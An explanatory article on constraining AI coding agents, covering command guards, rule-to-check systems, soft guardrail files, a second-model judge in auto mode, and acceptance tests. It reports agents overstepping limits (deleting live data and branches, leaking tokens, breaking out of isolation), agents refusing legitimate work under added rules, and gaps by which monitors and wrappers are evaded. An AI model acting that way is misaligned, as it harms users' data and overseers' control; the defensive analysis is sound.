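| Second model | Dangerous actions in any wording, if it judges them correctly | Actions it wrongly treats as authorised | Computing, some false blocks, and errors that are hard to predict |

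Delayed deletion and backups help recover data regardless of what caused the loss, including human error. Working in a separate environment protects live data only if the agent has no credentials for the live environment. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted the live volume.

Command rules are quick to write, but they miss some dangerous commands and block some harmless ones. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks of running three agent tools on the author's own collection of documents and scripts. A guard script compared each shell command with a list of forbidden patterns. In the session logs, it blocked all four attempted force pushes and 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents, though the other six may have been harmless. It missed a hard reset when an extra option came before the word "reset". It also blocked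 a harmless edit because the commit message quoted a forbidden command, and the same false block happened again weeks later.

For a rule like "do not delete production data", a restricted credential and an independent backup work well together, because the backup protects against harm that the credential still permits, such as overwritten records. A second model is more useful when whether a command is acceptable or dangerous depends on what the user asked for.

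### Turning written rules into code

ContextCov, the system that Sharma tested on 300 coding tasks, converts a project's context file into automatic checks:

1. It splits the file by its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a rule that makes sense by itself.
3. Another step sorts the rules into four groups: commands, source code, the structure of the project, and design principles that need judgement.
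4. A coding agent writes a short Python program for each rule in the first three groups. For design principles, it writes guidance for a model that will judge the code.
5. During the agent's session, wrapper scripts intercept tools such as npm, which installs packages, and reject forbidden commands with a message that names the rule. Other checks examine the code and report violations for the agent to fix.

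Developers can read and edit the checks before using them. Enforcement needs a language model only for judgements on design principles, so the other checks always give the same command the same verdict.

ContextCov produced 788 checks from the context files of 12 projects. With these checks, compliance rose from 67.0% to 88.3%, and no command or structure violations that they could detect remained. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs, 172 against 159 (p = 0.031), but the average task took 422 seconds instead of 328.

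The compliance figures overstate how well the system works, though. The agent received up to five rounds of feedback from the same checks that later scored its work, so it could raise its score by satisfying a faulty check. Faulty checks were fairly common. Human annotators examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and judged 82.8% to be real. A separate language model reviewed the finished patches and rated 30.1% of them clean with ContextCov and 29.2% without it. Sharma suggests that this model was flagging other things, which is plausible, but the improvement still lacks independent confirmation. The context files were also atypical, because a language model had written them from the projects' existing documentation.

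When an instruction is ambiguous, ContextCov enforces the strict reading. For example, "Use pnpm" makes it block three other package tools across the whole project, even if the instruction's author meant only one folder. Sharma accepts the false blocks because developers can override them, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed. Sharma also says that ContextCov is not a security barrier. Its wrappers intercept tools called by name, so an agent that used a tool's full file path would presumably bypass them.

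In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), people write the rules in a small formal language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, one rule applies just before a bank transfer and requires the agent to ask the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. A rule that tells the model to reconsider is hardly an enforced constraint, because the model still makes the decision. AgentSpec checks the rules after the agent plans an action and before the action runs, which adds only milliseconds.

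AgentSpec stopped an agent controlling a robot arm from completing any of its hazardous tasks. Without AgentSpec, the agent had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so it failed roughly one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed.

The evidence from coding is weaker than the headline claim that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe executions. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky requests, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code did not contain the intended fault. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. An ordinary user might inspect them less carefully. The researchers also wrote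 the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the results provide no evidence about whether a deletion rule works.

Language models can draft such rules too. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model flagged 87% of the risky code cases held back for testing. For the robot, they caught 71% of the hazards, and 96% of their flags were correct. These rules are good enough for a first draft, but a person should review them before a team relies on them.

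### Guardrails that are only words

"Guardrail" can mean an enforced constraint or a strongly worded instruction. Dai and Wang (2026) use it in the second sense in *AgentGuard*. Their system analysed 461 records of coding-agent failures and condensed them into 15 rules. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions and what to do instead. For each task, the agent loads the relevant rules as extra text. The rules "do not change tool permissions or intercept actions", so they are soft instructions.

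Dai and Wang tested the rules with Claude Code and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was already old at the time. The agent attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The rules reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised complete success from 21.7% to 35.0%. They added only 2.5% to the cost. But in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work. It never did so without the rules.

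The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, and every run used the same software project, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. It is still large enough that learned instructions are worth trying. But 80 of the 300 runs with the rules still went wrong, so they can't replace enforcement when a single failure can't be undone.

The guardrails in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026) are prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", written in a CLAUDE.md file that nothing enforces. The study measured whether Claude Code fixed bugs, not whether it obeyed the rules. The title could therefore mislead a reader looking for evidence in favour of enforcement.

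Zhang and colleagues started with 18 rules and removed one at a time, running the agent on 35 tasks. Removing any of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points, while removing any of four positive instructions, such as "follow code style", raised it by more than five. This pattern is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but it disappears if the cut-off is ten points. The prohibitions also did not help reliably. A ban on installing new packages was one of the three that seemed to help, but it was among the most harmful rules when the researchers applied each rule alone to 17 tasks the agent usually solved.

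Even the finding that rule files improve performance is shaky. The agent succeeded on 50.0% of tasks without a file and on between 56.9% and 63.8% with seven different files. But in another experiment on the same 58 tasks, it succeeded 60.3% of the time without any rules, more often than with four of the seven files.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, comes closer to comparing written rules with enforcement. He gave agents small programming jobs in which they could misuse a mock online service, for instance by calling a forbidden address or taking a destructive shortcut. In 90 runs, a gate in front of the service was set to block forbidden requests. Agents made such requests in five of these runs, three without a rules file and two with one, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of 45 other runs, which had no gate and a neutral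 file in place of the rules.

These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file changed behaviour. Dhuri did find that the file could lower an agent's test results. OpenAI's Codex agent passed 99.0% of hidden tests without it and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Two of the file's rules conflicted. One required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the safeguard and failed tests that did not allow for it. A team should therefore test a new instruction on ordinary tasks, just as it would test an enforced constraint.

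### Claude Code's auto mode

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with the judgement of a second model. Anthropic keeps a log of misbehaviour by its own agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness.

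In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because version control makes the edits easy to review. The second model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a dangerous command, and hostile text in a file can't reach the second model directly. But without this information, the second model can't check some facts, such as whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

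The judge first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reviews anything it flagged at more length. If it still blocks it, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Type of error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
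|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from employees' real sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false blocks, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry only once. If the false-block rate is 0.4% per call, a session of 100 calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰).

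The most important figure, 17%, comes from the smallest set. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of actions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives

(0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074, or about 9% to 30%

The judge may therefore miss between one in 11 and nearly one in three overeager actions. The count of nine is inferred from the percentage. The quick check's 6.6% does not match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

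The interval accounts only for sampling error. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set while tuning the quick check, so the miss rate on new incidents could be higher. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR" (pull request), for example, does not authorise a force push.

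Auto mode later did better on an easier test. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. The test was easier because those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas overeager actions often look like reasonable steps towards what the user wants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

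Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for attacks that got through. Anthropic then strengthened the judge and had Apollo test it again with attacks that were new to the judge. The stronger version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Fixes like this can open new gaps, so a team needs to repeat the old tests as well as try new ones.

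Administrators can add hard denials for actions that nobody should approve, and these apply even if a user asks for the action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026, but non-interactive ones still started in manual mode. A team that runs agents from scheduled scripts should check which mode those agents use.

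### An acceptance test

Before relying on a constraint, a team needs two figures:

miss rate = forbidden actions that got through ÷ forbidden actions attempted

false-block rate = acceptable actions stopped ÷ acceptable actions attempted

It can measure them as follows:

1. List the forbidden and acceptable actions, and decide which error rates would be good enough, before running anything.
2. In a disposable copy of the system, try the forbidden action by hand. Use every route the agent might have, including scripts, web interfaces and any other credentials on the machine.
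3. Replay past incidents with the constraint on. Let each run continue after a block, so that any workaround has time to appear, and judge the outcome from the server's records.
4. Run a varied set of ordinary tasks with the constraint on and off. Compare the number completed and the time taken, and count the false blocks.
5. Put the constraint into use and log attempts, blocks, overrides and losses. Repeat the test when the model, harness or permissions change.

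A team should test a limit even when it is sure the limit is enforced. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

As in OpenAI's replays, a constraint can miss only in runs where the agent attempts the forbidden action. Suppose a team replays an incident 200 times, the agent attempts the deletion in 60 runs, and the constraint stops 57 of those attempts. The miss rate is 3 out of 60, or 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%. Dividing by all 200 runs would give a misleading 1.5%. One minus the miss rate can replace the guessed share of losses prevented in the break-even calculation, provided the replayed attempts resemble those in actual use.

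The number of trials needed depends on the constraint. A database that rejects a deletion because the account lacks permission will reject the same command next time, so it makes more sense to test other routes than to repeat the command. A second model's verdicts can vary with small changes in the conversation. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 5% of some kind of action, a team needs 59 attempts without a miss.

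If the constraint depends on permission, the test should include the same command with and without permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrail models this way, placing each of 40 scenarios in four authorisation contexts. A guardrail that blocks every deletion would do well on a test made only of incidents, but it would be useless to an engineer who had asked for a deletion.

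The test environment can also be faulty. An error in Dhuri's script left the gate on in runs meant to show what agents would do without it, so he could not measure the effect of the rules file in those runs. His harness also mistakenly gave every agent the access keys of four AI companies, and one agent printed them all. Running the forbidden action once against a harmless copy, with the constraint off, shows whether the constraint is what stops the action.

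Once the constraint is in use, counts of blocks are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto-mode sessions at Gusto, a business-software company, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the system is "doing real work". Some of those denials may be false blocks, and someone would have to read a sample to find out. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but people chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

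### Loosening and retiring rules

Rules accumulate because incidents prompt teams to add them, while nothing prompts teams to remove them. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project, the main context file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. When he capped its length, he moved rules into other files, and the total kept rising. He cut the total by a third, but it then grew 27% in three weeks.

To test whether old fixes were still needed, he replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with each fix and three times without. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure never occurred, with or without the fix. In the fourth, the failure was outdated counts in the documentation. The agent left them wrong in all three runs without an automatic check, but corrected them in both of the runs it completed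 with the check.

The results are a good reason to review old rules, but not to delete many of them. Three clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 63% at 95% confidence (since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05). One of the original failures was a hard reset that destroyed unsaved notes. The agent never attempted a reset in the replays, so the replays didn't test the guard. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi acknowledges this, and also that the original failures involved other models.

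A written rule that makes no difference may be obsolete, or it may never have worked. In another of the replays, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 greatly overestimated how long a job would take in two out of three runs, both with and without a rule about estimates. Deleting that rule would lose nothing, but the overestimates would need another solution.

Enforced constraints need a different standard. If a credential takes little work to maintain and prevents a permanent loss, a year without an attempted deletion is not a reason to remove it, because the agent may attempt one next year, perhaps after a model update. It makes more sense to loosen a constraint when it repeatedly stops the same harmless action. For example, the guard that blocked a quoted command could ignore text inside commit messages. After narrowing the guard, the team should repeat the acceptance test, including the incidents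 the guard stopped before the change.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends setting a date to retest each rule and recording which model prompted it. Where the harm is reversible, a team can first switch the rule from blocking to warning for a few weeks. Attempts will still appear in the log, and if they are frequent and harmful, the team can restore the block.
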